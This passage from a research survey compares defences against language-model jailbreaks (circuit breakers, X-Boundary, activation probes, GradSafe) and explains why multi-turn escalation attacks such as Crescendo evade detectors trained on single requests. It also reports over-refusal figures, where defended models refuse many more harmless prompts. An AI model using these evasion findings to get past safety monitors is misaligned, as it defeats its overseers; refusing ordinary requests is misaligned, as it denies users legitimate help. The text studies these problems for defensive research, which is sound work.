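The attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral-7B. Scores on general ability tests dropped by less than 1 percent. One of the nine attacks alters the input vectors directly instead of the words. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of that kind of attack to 100 percent with a few simple changes.

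Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data, to compare reading the activations with changing them. The probes checked every token of the answer and stopped it as soon as they flagged one. Their thresholds gave about the same refusal rate on harmless requests as circuit breakers. Across five test settings on Llama-3-8B, average attack success was 32.6 percent without a defence, 9.0 percent with a linear probe and 3.1 percent with circuit breakers. The linear probe therefore achieved four fifths of the reduction that circuit breakers did, though against attackers who did not know it was there.

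### The examples decide where the boundary falls

For the harmful examples, Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers. They removed any that closely resembled the harmful requests in HarmBench, which they used for testing. The harmless examples came from ordinary chat data and from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Llama-3 already refuses many harmful requests, so some training examples had to bypass the refusal to produce the internal states behind a harmful answer. The researchers did this by deleting the request and keeping only the answer, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. They also added refusals to the harmless examples so that training would keep the model refusing harmful requests. Without these added refusals, the attack success rate was lower, at 0.6 percent,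 but the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, dropped from 8.0 to 7.7.

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues divided the harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model was well protected against harm in its own category. Its protection in other categories depended largely on their similarity to the training category, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The method therefore depended on having seen similar harm in training, though not on knowing the attack. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations, and circuit breakers trained on single requests remain vulnerable to attacks that escalate over several turns.

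### Over-refusal and the missing comparison

Circuit breakers also made the models refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal). On 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. The increase was much larger on requests that mention something dangerous for an innocent reason.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, use the term "boundary-safe" for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about the harmful effects of methamphetamine on the body. The activations for this question may be close to those for a request for help making the drug. One circuit-breaker loss compares harmful activations with their original values, and the other does the same for harmless activations, but neither compares harmful activations with harmless ones. An adapter that diverts the activations for the drug-making request will therefore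 probably divert those for the harmless question too, unless the harmless training examples include something similar.

X-Boundary adds the missing comparison. It keeps the two circuit-breaker losses, with the rerouting loss renamed the erase loss:

$$L_{\text{erase}}=\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(0,\ \cos(a_{\text{new}}(x_i^h),\,a_{\text{old}}(x_i^h))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\frac1n\sum_i\big\|a_{\text{new}}(x_i)-a_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\|_2$$

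The retained examples $x_i$ are ordinary conversations, boundary-safe questions with helpful answers, and refusals of harmful requests. The new separate loss uses pairs that each consist of a refusal $x_i^r$ and a boundary-safe question with its answer, $x_i^b$:

$$L_{\text{separate}}=\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(0,\ \cos(a_{\text{new}}(x_i^r),\,a_{\text{old}}(x_i^b))\big)$$

The weights again change during training:

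$$L = k\,\frac{t}{\beta}\,L_{\text{retain}} + k\Big(1-\frac{t}{\beta}\Big)\big(L_{\text{erase}}+L_{\text{separate}}\big)$$

For Llama-3-8B, $k$ is 10, $\beta$ is 300 and training lasts 180 steps. The weight on the retain loss therefore rises from 0 to 6, while the weights on the other two losses each fall from 10 to 4.

### Refusals as a stand-in for harmful states

The separate loss is meant to separate harmful activations from boundary-safe ones, but it uses the activations of refusals in place of the harmful ones. Lu and colleagues reason that the erase loss moves harmful activations out of their old positions while the retain loss preserves the refusals, so most harmful activations end up where the refusals are. Moving refusals away from boundary-safe activations should then move the harmful ones too.

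The retain and separate losses can conflict. The retain loss is 0 only if a refusal's activation stays where it was, and the separate loss is 0 only if that activation's cosine with the boundary-safe activation is not positive. If the cosine was positive in the original model, both losses can't be 0, and the result depends on how they are weighted. On prompts from OR-Bench, a large benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the separate loss widened the angle between helpful answers and refusals, as intended, and kept the activations of the helpful answers closer to their original values.

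The substitution is less secure, because models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Husieva and Alvarez summarise evidence that activations at the last token of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the token that closes the user's turn cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, as may happen in a successful jailbreak. If the erase loss has not moved the activations of a new attack towards refusal, the separate loss does not correct them.

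Even when the erase loss works, a harmful state does not always lead to a refusal. In one example from a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, X-Boundary turned the dangerous part of the reasoning into gibberish. Lu and colleagues use hand-written rules to detect such gibberish and replace the response with a refusal.

### Results on three models

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Lu and colleagues used the same harmful examples for circuit breakers and X-Boundary, including some from multi-turn attacks. They tested both methods on ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo, and measured over-refusal on XSTest, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest. The table's figures are percentages, and the last column is the average over the four over-refusal sets.

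| Model and defence | ActorAttack success | RedQueen success | Crescendo success | OR-Bench refusals | Average refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 31.1 |
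| X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 4.3 | 12.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| X-Boundary | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 19.8 |

X-Boundary was not more robust than circuit breakers in any of the nine comparisons, but it refused far fewer harmless prompts on every model. On PHTest, however, Llama-3-8B still refused 28.7 percent of harmless prompts with X-Boundary, compared with 13.7 percent with no added defence. In the version published in November 2025, Lu and colleagues extend the claim to single-turn attacks and again put the reduction in over-refusal at about 20 percent. In the March figures for Llama-3-8B, that reduction is 20 percentage points relative to circuit breakers.

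The robustness came mostly from the training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse the multi-turn attacks but has no loss on activations, reduced the three attack success rates on Llama-3-8B to 19.5, 0.5 and 8 percent. On Mistral-7B, however, ActorAttack still succeeded 37.5 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 15 percent with circuit breakers. The loss on activations therefore mattered more on some models than on others.

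### What each ingredient contributed

Lu and colleagues added the parts of their training method one at a time. On Llama-3-8B, harmful single-turn examples alone lowered the success rates of ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo to 36.5, 5 and 18 percent. Adding multi-turn examples lowered them further, to 16.5, 0.5 and 10 percent, but raised refusals on OR-Bench from 14.3 to 36 percent. Adding boundary-safe examples to the retained set reduced these refusals to 11.7 percent, and adding the separate loss reduced them to 8 percent. Neither of these last two steps changed any attack success rate by more than 1.5 points.

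Averaged over the four refusal benchmarks, the extra boundary-safe examples account for three quarters of the gain in usability on Llama-3-8B, two thirds on Mistral-7B and three fifths on Qwen2.5-7B. The separate loss, which was added last, accounts for the rest.

The separate loss helps most clearly on prompts unlike the training examples. The boundary-safe examples come from the same source as OR-Bench, with overlap with the test set filtered out, while people wrote the XSTest and OKTest prompts by hand. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the examples cut OR-Bench refusals from 34 to 6.3 percent but hardly helped on the handwritten prompts, where refusals fell from 20.4 to 18 percent on XSTest and rose from 26 to 28.3 percent on OKTest. Adding the separate loss lowered these rates to 10.4 and 16.7 percent. On Llama-3-8B, which received 500 boundary-safe examples instead of 100, the examples helped on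 handwritten prompts even without the separate loss.

Lu and colleagues tested different numbers of boundary-safe examples without the separate loss and found that adding more made attacks more successful. With 500 examples, the training hardly reduced attack success. In the step-by-step comparison on Llama-3-8B, however, ActorAttack succeeded only 15 percent of the time with 500 examples, so the right number probably varies between models.

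On reasoning models, usability and robustness no longer separate neatly by source. Lu and colleagues tested two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the Llama-based one, circuit breakers lowered the success rate of ActorAttack only from 83.5 to 77.5 percent and that of RedQueen from 58.5 to 55 percent. X-Boundary lowered them to 34 and 27 percent. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have different activations and that X-Boundary makes training easier. In their tests on ordinary models, its training loss reached a set level 18 to 26 percent sooner. They did not add the ingredients one at a time on the reasoning models, so it is unclear which of them caused the improvement.

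### Why a clear gap in a plot is weak evidence

Lu and colleagues also support their claim of an exact boundary with two-dimensional plots of activations from layer 10 of Llama-3-8B. They made the plots with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Some boundary-safe points lie among the harmful ones without X-Boundary, but the two groups are clearly apart with it.

The plotted points are harmful and boundary-safe questions with their answers, the same kinds of examples that the losses use. Layer 10 is also one of the layers the erase loss applies to. A gap there is good evidence that the training worked as intended on such examples. The width of the gap means little, because t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups.

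In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, such a gap concerns the source error. A plot of source-like examples contains no information about the divergence or the joint error. Two models could have identical plots but respond differently to the tenth turn of a harmful role play. The adapters in one might still divert the activations, while those in the other leave them unchanged and the model complies. Distinguishing the two models would require examples of such role play.

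The plots would be more useful if they included attacks left out of training and harmless conversations of the same length. The AUROC of a frozen and a refitted boundary on those conversations would be better still. The success rates against RedQueen and Crescendo are more informative than the plots because they measure how the model behaves under attacks that were not used to produce its training examples.

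### How far the tests reached

The multi-turn examples come from a dataset of 1,680 dialogues that Ren and colleagues built with their ActorAttack method. Three of them, Xiaoya Lu, Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao, also co-wrote *X-Boundary*. Lu and colleagues put the questions from these dialogues to DeepSeek's chat model and kept the answers that a classifier judged harmful. They filtered the training goals to avoid overlap with HarmBench, which supplied the goals for the ActorAttack test. The test therefore measures transfer to new goals under the attack method used in training. It also replays fixed questions, so the attacker cannot adapt to the defended model.

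RedQueen and Crescendo test transfer to attacks other than ActorAttack. Adding the training examples reduced ActorAttack's success rate by the most percentage points on all three models, as expected if the examples favoured that attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate fell by 47.5 points for ActorAttack, 18 for Crescendo and 6 for RedQueen. But ActorAttack also had the highest success rate before the examples were added. Relative to each attack's earlier rate, the reduction was largest for ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but not on Llama-3-8B. The results therefore show some extra benefit against ActorAttack, but also real transfer to the other attacks.

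It is hard to tell from the Crescendo results how much transfer there is. The success rates are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 attempts per model. With that many attempts, a measured rate of 10 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 21 percent.

It is also unclear what the models learned from multi-turn data. For circuit breakers, the paper's appendix describes adding the harmful answers with "their corresponding single-turn queries". If this means the original blunt requests, the new examples contained the kind of answer that a multi-turn attack produces, but not the conversation that led to it. The gain would then come from recognising the answers, which fits the original argument for circuit breakers. It would provide little evidence about whether the model recognises a harmful purpose as it develops over several turns.

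Other teams have also found substantial protection. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that X-Boundary lowered the success rate of its own set of multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1 to 18.1 percent. In *D-Judge* (2026), circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6 to 17 percent. But the same attack can vary in strength from one test to another. Crescendo succeeded 60 percent of the time against Llama-3-8B with no added defence in *NEXUS* (2025), compared with 34 percent in the test by Lu and colleagues. The 10 percent success rate they found with X-Boundary may therefore understate how often a stronger version of the attack would succeed.

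The harmless side of the boundary has had less testing. XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest all consist of single prompts, so they cannot show how often X-Boundary interrupts a long, innocent conversation about a sensitive subject. *AnchorRep* (2026) points out that counting refusals can also miss failures, because defences of this kind can make a model answer a safe prompt with gibberish instead of refusing. It proposes a separate measure, the share of garbled answers to 1,320 difficult but harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

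## Conversations that escalate turn by turn

Circuit breakers trained on single requests protect a model much less when an attacker escalates over several turns. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness and looked for its cause in the model's activations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They ran Crescendo, an attack Russinovich helped create, against Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers. An automated attacker had up to ten turns to obtain each of ten kinds of harmful answer, and could take back and reword a message up to ten times. A second language model judged whether the attack succeeded.

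Crescendo succeeded in 64.2 percent of attempts on the original model and 54.2 percent with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8 percent with circuit breakers for their own set of attacks, which were all single-turn. The two teams used different harmful requests and judges, so it is fairer to compare each result with the same team's result without circuit breakers. Circuit breakers prevented 90 percent of otherwise successful attacks in the tests by Zou and colleagues, and 16 percent in the Crescendo test.

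Even the 16 percent figure is uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues planned 20 attempts per objective, but most of their success rates are not multiples of 5 percent, so some attempts evidently did not count. The percentages fit 111 successes in 173 attempts on the original model and 83 in 153 with circuit breakers. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The effect of circuit breakers also varied by objective. The success rate fell from 55.6 to 7.1 percent for one request about an improvised weapon, but rose from 52.9 to 62.5 percent for a request about modifying a firearm.

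Lu and colleagues found that circuit breakers trained only on single-turn examples gave more protection, nearly halving Crescendo's success rate. However, their version of the attack was weaker to begin with.

### The same answer with more of its history

To see how the model represented the harmful answers, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on the data that Zou and colleagues had used for circuit breakers. They took 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless request-answer pairs and treated each answer token as a separate example. The classifier was a small neural network, so its boundary could be curved. For the original model, its input came from the last layer, and for the model with circuit breakers, it came from layer 20, where the rerouting loss had been applied.

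The classifiers were right on 99.7 percent of held-out tokens for the original model and 99.9 percent for the model with circuit breakers. These figures probably overstate their accuracy on new answers, because the team split the data by token, which allowed tokens from the same answer to appear in both the training and test sets.

They then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand, because the automated judge did not always agree with their definition of success. For each attack they kept the text of the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. If $x_k$ is the last $k$ exchanges, $T$ the set of token positions in the final answer and $f$ the frozen classifier, the share of the answer that counts as harmful is

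$$H(k)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a_i(x_k))=\text{harmful}\big]$$

With $k=1$, the model receives only the last message and the answer. The answer's wording never changes, so any change in $H$ must come from the context.

The share tended to fall as $k$ increased for both models. Most of the drop usually came between $k=1$ and $k=2$, when the model received one earlier exchange. With the whole conversation included, the answer's activations were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. The firearm conversation did not show the early drop, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that it may be unlike anything in the harmful training data.

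Three further experiments tested what in the history caused the change.

In the first, the team replaced the whole history with a blunt request for the same harmful content. The classifier then labelled a considerably larger share of tokens as harmful in all five cases. So it could recognise these answers as harmful, but whether it did depended on what came before them.

In the second, they packed the history, including the model's earlier replies, into one long user message. The share stayed almost the same as in the real conversation, so it seems to matter little whether the template marks the earlier replies as the model's own. But the share was already low in the real conversation and had little room to fall, so the close match is less informative than it looks. The model with circuit breakers still gave a harmful answer to four of the five packed messages.

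In the third, they masked the model's earlier replies so that the final answer could not draw on them through attention. The share of harmful tokens rose for some conversations, which suggests the model's own replies had helped make the final answer look harmless. It hardly changed for others, where the user's messages probably had most of the influence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that each message in a Crescendo attack lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a harmless region and the model keeps complying. Their data fit this explanation but are limited to five conversations, one attack and one family of models. They acknowledge that the classifier may be responding to some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the data it was trained on.

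A more serious gap for judging the boundary is that every conversation they scored was an attack. The frozen classifier clearly had a high miss rate, but an AUROC can't be calculated without harmless conversations of similar length. Harmless answers might have moved just as far in the same direction, in which case a new threshold would have been enough.

### Reading the user's messages

Husieva and Alvarez did compare attacks with harmless conversations, and found what sounds like the opposite. In their data, the two became easier to separate as the attack proceeded. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, with up to ten turns per attempt and 20 attempts per goal.

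They trained on 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic. Subtracting within each pair should cancel much of the topic, so the resulting direction is less likely to represent, say, chemistry in general. For testing, they took 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from a different dataset, keeping only goals fairly unlike the training ones.

At each turn they gave the model four versions of the input:

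| Condition | Input to the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole conversation so far | Measures the message together with its history |
| No context | The current user message alone | Shows how much evidence of harm is in the message itself |
| Neutral context | Harmless filler turns, then the blunt harmful goal | Separates the effect of a long history from the effect of an attack |
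| Compressed context | The whole conversation in one user message | Shows whether the division into turns matters |

They computed several directions as differences of means. The single-turn direction compares harmful and harmless goals presented alone. A control direction uses the same goals after harmless filler turns. The final-turn direction compares the last turns of attack conversations with the last turns of harmless ones. All of these come from the last token of the user's message. A fourth direction, from the token that closes the user's turn, compares successful attacks with failed ones:

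$$v_{\text{final}}=\mu_{\text{harm}}^{\text{last turn}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}^{\text{last turn}},\qquad v_{\text{outcome}}=\mu_{\text{success}}-\mu_{\text{failure}}$$

The final-turn direction had the highest AUROC overall and was steady across layers. The single-turn and control directions varied more and were less reliable in the earlier layers. Separation was weak early in a conversation and substantially better in the middle and late parts, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Separation was best in the middle to late layers.

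Husieva and Alvarez separated harmful from harmless messages best when they used the full conversation, since some of the evidence of harm was in the earlier turns. Compressing the conversation into one message generally lowered the AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. Packing the history together made almost no difference for Bullwinkel and colleagues, but they counted how many tokens of a harmful answer fell on one side of a boundary. The ranking can get worse while the share of harmful tokens stays near its minimum.

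The directions also differed between attacks. A direction generally worked best on the attack it came from and moderately well on the others. Transfer was weakest to and from X-Teaming. The cosines between the directions were low to moderate. Crescendo and ActorAttack had the most similar directions, while X-Teaming's was nearly perpendicular to both.

The harmless test goals, such as finding the entry fees for the Grand Canyon or removing rust from a bicycle, were easy to tell from attacks, which probably raised the AUROC. A detector that passes this test may still mistake a nurse's questions about overdoses for an attack. The attacks also have a distinctive style, because the program that wrote them was steering the conversation towards a goal. A direction fitted on their final turns may partly detect that steering.

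Later messages may be more explicit about the harmful purpose, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest. If so, a filter that reads only the text would also do better as the conversation went on. The rise in AUROC is good evidence that a late message, read with its history, contains a usable signal, but weaker evidence that the model understood the purpose early.

### A model can recognise harm and still comply

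Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 work on harmfulness and refusal, offer an explanation for why a model may not refuse even when the signal is present. Deleting the template tokens that follow a harmful instruction made models much less likely to refuse it. A model has already processed the whole request by the last token of the instruction, so something relevant to refusal had to happen between that token and the last template token.

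To test whether the clusters reflect harmfulness or refusal, the researchers computed one cluster centre from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it accepted. They then took harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which centre each was nearer to.

The accepted harmful instructions were nearer to the harmful cluster at the last token of the instruction, but nearer to the accepted harmless cluster at the last template token. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. The last token of the instruction was the only position examined where both kinds of instruction were nearer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness in every model.

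Zhao and colleagues raise another possible reading. The model might have misjudged how harmful these instructions were by the last template token, in which case the clusters would still reflect harm. They tested this with a reply inversion task. After a request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No", a word associated with refusal, now meant that the request was harmless.

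Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both should have produced "Certainly". This is stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect.

When Zhao and colleagues presented the work online, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly produce words that express refusal, and that they named it for its effect when added. The objection makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents, but the two directions still had different effects.

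The two directions are also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. In the idealised example with class means at −2 and 2, a probe turned that far from the correct direction would have an AUROC of 0.61. Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise found in *LLM-VA* that models represent whether an input is safe and whether to answer it along nearly perpendicular directions.

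Zhao and colleagues found that some types of single-turn jailbreak weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. They built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness clusters. On Qwen2 it correctly classified 75 percent of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

Husieva and Alvarez's results suggest that the same separation persists through a conversation. Their outcome direction had low cosine similarity with the harmfulness directions and separated its cases less well. However, it is only a stand-in for refusal, because they counted an attack as successful if a judge scored the final answer at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer can score lower because the model refused or because the answer was useless.

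How far the refusal signal falls depends on what the earlier turns contain. *ALTSTEER* (2026) scores requests with a fixed refusal direction at the last token. This check flagged 93.0 percent of harmful requests on their own and 89.5 percent when one harmless exchange on a related topic came first. The final request was still blunt, so this mainly shows that a short, harmless history weakens the check only slightly. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that the score along a fixed refusal direction in Llama-3-8B fell almost to zero under one escalating attack but stayed clearly positive under ActorAttack and X-Teaming.

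### Answer tokens, user messages and refitting

The two teams measured different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the model's representations during its answer, using a boundary fitted on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez measured them at the end of the user's message, and their best direction came from the final turns of conversations. The harmful purpose could be detectable in the message even when a boundary fitted in another context classifies the answer as harmless.

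The choice of tokens is probably not the whole explanation, because a boundary on answer tokens can work under other attacks. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a harmfulness direction by comparing harmless answers with harmful ones, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction so that the model would comply with plain requests. They then applied the harmfulness direction to answers produced by three single-turn jailbreaks.

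One jailbreak gave the model a persona, one reworded the request and one disguised it as code. The rewording and the code disguise suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, but it reappeared in the answers. The signal in the answers was strong for the persona and the rewording, and their points on the plot lay among those of ordinary harmful answers. It was weaker for the code disguise, but still distinct from harmless answers. The plot shows each attack at the token where its signal was strongest, so it makes detection look somewhat easier than it would be in use.

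So a direction fitted on ordinary harmful answers also worked on answers obtained with single-turn jailbreaks, while the classifier of Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly failed on answers obtained by escalation. Their blunt-request experiment also suggests that the conversation history caused this failure, because the same answer tokens received a different score when the history changed. The papers are only loosely comparable because they use different models, layers and classifiers.

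Refitting probably explains much of the remaining difference. Husieva and Alvarez fitted their final-turn direction to labelled examples of the kind of conversation they tested it on, while the classifier of Bullwinkel and colleagues had no such examples. Its failure means that the old boundary was in the wrong place for these conversations, but a boundary refitted to them might have worked.

| Study | What it reads | Where the boundary was fitted | Result |
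|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Answer tokens | Single exchanges | Fewer tokens count as harmful as history is added |
| Husieva and Alvarez, single-turn direction | Last token of the user's message | Single requests | Some separation, less reliable |
| Husieva and Alvarez, final-turn direction | Last token of the user's message | Final turns of conversations | Best separation, improving over the conversation |
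| Chua and colleagues | Answer tokens | Answers to plain requests | Harm visible under three single-turn jailbreaks |

Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Husieva and Alvarez ran the decisive experiment, which would compare the AUROC of a frozen boundary and a refitted one in separating answer tokens in successful escalations from those in harmless conversations of the same length. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that circuit breakers worked better against Crescendo when the training data included harmful answers from multi-turn attacks. This suggests that harmful answers could still be told apart from harmless ones, but training changes the model's weights and may have created a separation that the original activations lacked.

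### A frozen detector with real conversations on the harmless side

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, supply the harmless conversations that the Crescendo study lacks, although their detector does not read activations. It uses GradSafe, a method for single prompts that pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, which is the change in the model's weights that would make this reply more or less likely. The score is the cosine between that gradient and a fixed reference $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ averaged over unsafe prompts:

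$$S(x)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,\text{"Sure"}),\,g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

To apply the detector to a conversation, they score every run of $W$ consecutive user messages, leaving out the model's replies, and keep the highest score. With $W=1$, they score each user message separately.

The first test used 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, on Llama-3.1-8B. With windows of three messages, the AUROC for distinguishing the jailbreaks from 183 artificial harmless conversations was 0.98, but it fell to 0.76 with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. A threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90 percent of the real ones. Resetting the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the scores would still separate jailbreaks from real conversations less well than from artificial ones.

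Against real conversations, single messages gave better results than longer windows. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages in the same window add noise to the gradient and pull it away from the unsafe reference. Husieva and Alvarez found that more history helped, but they fitted their final-turn direction on conversations, so it could capture what a harmful history looks like, whereas the GradSafe reference came from single prompts.

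The frozen detector did much worse on Crescendo, even though the attacker had not optimised against it. On 149 successful attacks, its AUROC was 0.50 with single messages, the same as guessing. With windows of three messages it was about 0.31, so the attacks tended to score below ordinary conversations. The detector also isn't given the model's replies, so it misses any harmful context in them.

Conversation length may partly explain the value of 0.31, which looks like an inversion. The successful attacks averaged 3.13 user messages. Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat conversations in length to the human-written attacks, which were longer, and 63 percent of the WildChat conversations had more than three user messages. Because the detector keeps the highest score, longer conversations have more chances to reach a high one. Testing it on harmless conversations as long as the Crescendo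 attacks would show how much of the inversion remains.

The detector's performance also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, its ranking was close to chance, and reading the full history worked better than reading single messages.

### Which movement fits the evidence

For the user's late messages, a partial rotation is the best-supported explanation. Refitting on final turns improved the separation, the directions for different attacks had low cosine similarity, and a direction from one attack still worked moderately well on another. This is an inference, because low cosine similarity can also come from differences in writing style between the attack programs. Still, it gives developers a reason to include several kinds of attack when they refit a probe, since a probe refitted only on Crescendo examples would probably be weaker against X-Teaming.

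Bullwinkel and colleagues' data on the answer tokens fit any of the four movements. The movement could be an offset if harmless answers in long conversations shift by the same amount. Retraining circuit breakers helped, which is indirect evidence against overlap, but distinguishing the other three would require data from harmless conversations.

A Crescendo attack may open with a question that a history student could ask in exactly the same words. While the two conversations are identical, the model's activations are identical too, so no new threshold, refitted direction or curved boundary can separate the attacker from the student.

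## Directions that reverse during a conversation

The clearest case of a reversal comes from research on factuality. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a direction in the internal representations of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. By the end of some conversations, false answers about the topic under discussion scored higher along that direction than true ones. For general science, true answers still scored higher. The researchers did not test harmfulness, but like many builders of safety probes, they fitted a direction on short inputs and applied it unchanged later in a conversation.

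### Following a direction from turn to turn

If most of the training questions had the answer "yes", a probe could learn to detect that word instead of whether an answer is true. To prevent this, the team had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. The team then removed ambiguous questions by hand. The general set covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and facts about the model, such as whether it is a large language model. Other sets each covered the topic of one conversation.

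The team ran the model on each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" already entered as its answer, and recorded the activation at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have chosen. The team then fitted a logistic regression on 90 percent of the general questions to predict from the activation whether an answer was true.

To follow the direction through a conversation, the researchers computed a margin score. Let $a_i^+$ be the true answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^-$ the false one, and $\phi$ the regression's score before its conversion to a probability. Over a set of questions $Q$,

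$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q_i\in Q}\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall than false ones, and negative when they score lower. An offset added to both scores cannot make the margin negative, because it cancels in the subtraction. But the margin is a sum, so a few large reversals can outweigh many questions that kept their order. It therefore does not show how many questions reversed.

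### Opposite day

In the first test, the researchers fitted the direction on questions with no conversation before them. They then placed the held-out questions after a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The announcement is followed by two sample questions with false answers. The margin fell sharply after the announcement and became negative after the samples. A direction fitted on yes/no questions about ethics reversed in the same way. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

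Gemma largely followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. The direction may therefore have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the regression on a mixture of plain questions and the same questions in the opposite-day context. This produced a factuality direction that stayed consistent in both contexts. The earlier direction had therefore inverted because its training data contained no cases in which the true answer and the expected answer differed, not because of an exclusive-or pattern, which no flat boundary can separate. They used the refitted direction in their later experiments, which makes the reversals found there harder to dismiss.

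### Replayed conversations

The researchers replayed the two main conversations to Gemma as if it had written them, and changed the assistant's name to match. One was part of a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. The other was a role play, written by a different language model, in which the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and ends by describing itself as a god.

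In both conversations, the margin for questions on the topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. In the consciousness conversation, true and false answers also both shifted towards the false end.

Some of the stability on general questions may come from the choice of layer. The team chose the layer that best separated held-out general questions, using contexts that included the test conversations. However, the topic questions scored below the general ones at every layer where factuality could be read reliably, so this difference does not depend on the choice of layer.

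The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Facts about the model | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

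The percentages are consistent with sets of 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras, or multiples of those numbers. If the sets were that small, the model went from 19 correct answers to 8 on consciousness and from 14 to none on chakras.

The consciousness questions have another weakness. Their labels treat "no" as the true answer when the model is asked whether it has subjective experience, but philosophers disagree about whether it does. The labels for the chakra questions are less open to dispute, and the direction reversed on those questions too.

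The team also held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, in case replaying a script was an artificial test. They kept the user's messages as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed, and the topic questions reversed again.

### Arguments, corrections and stories

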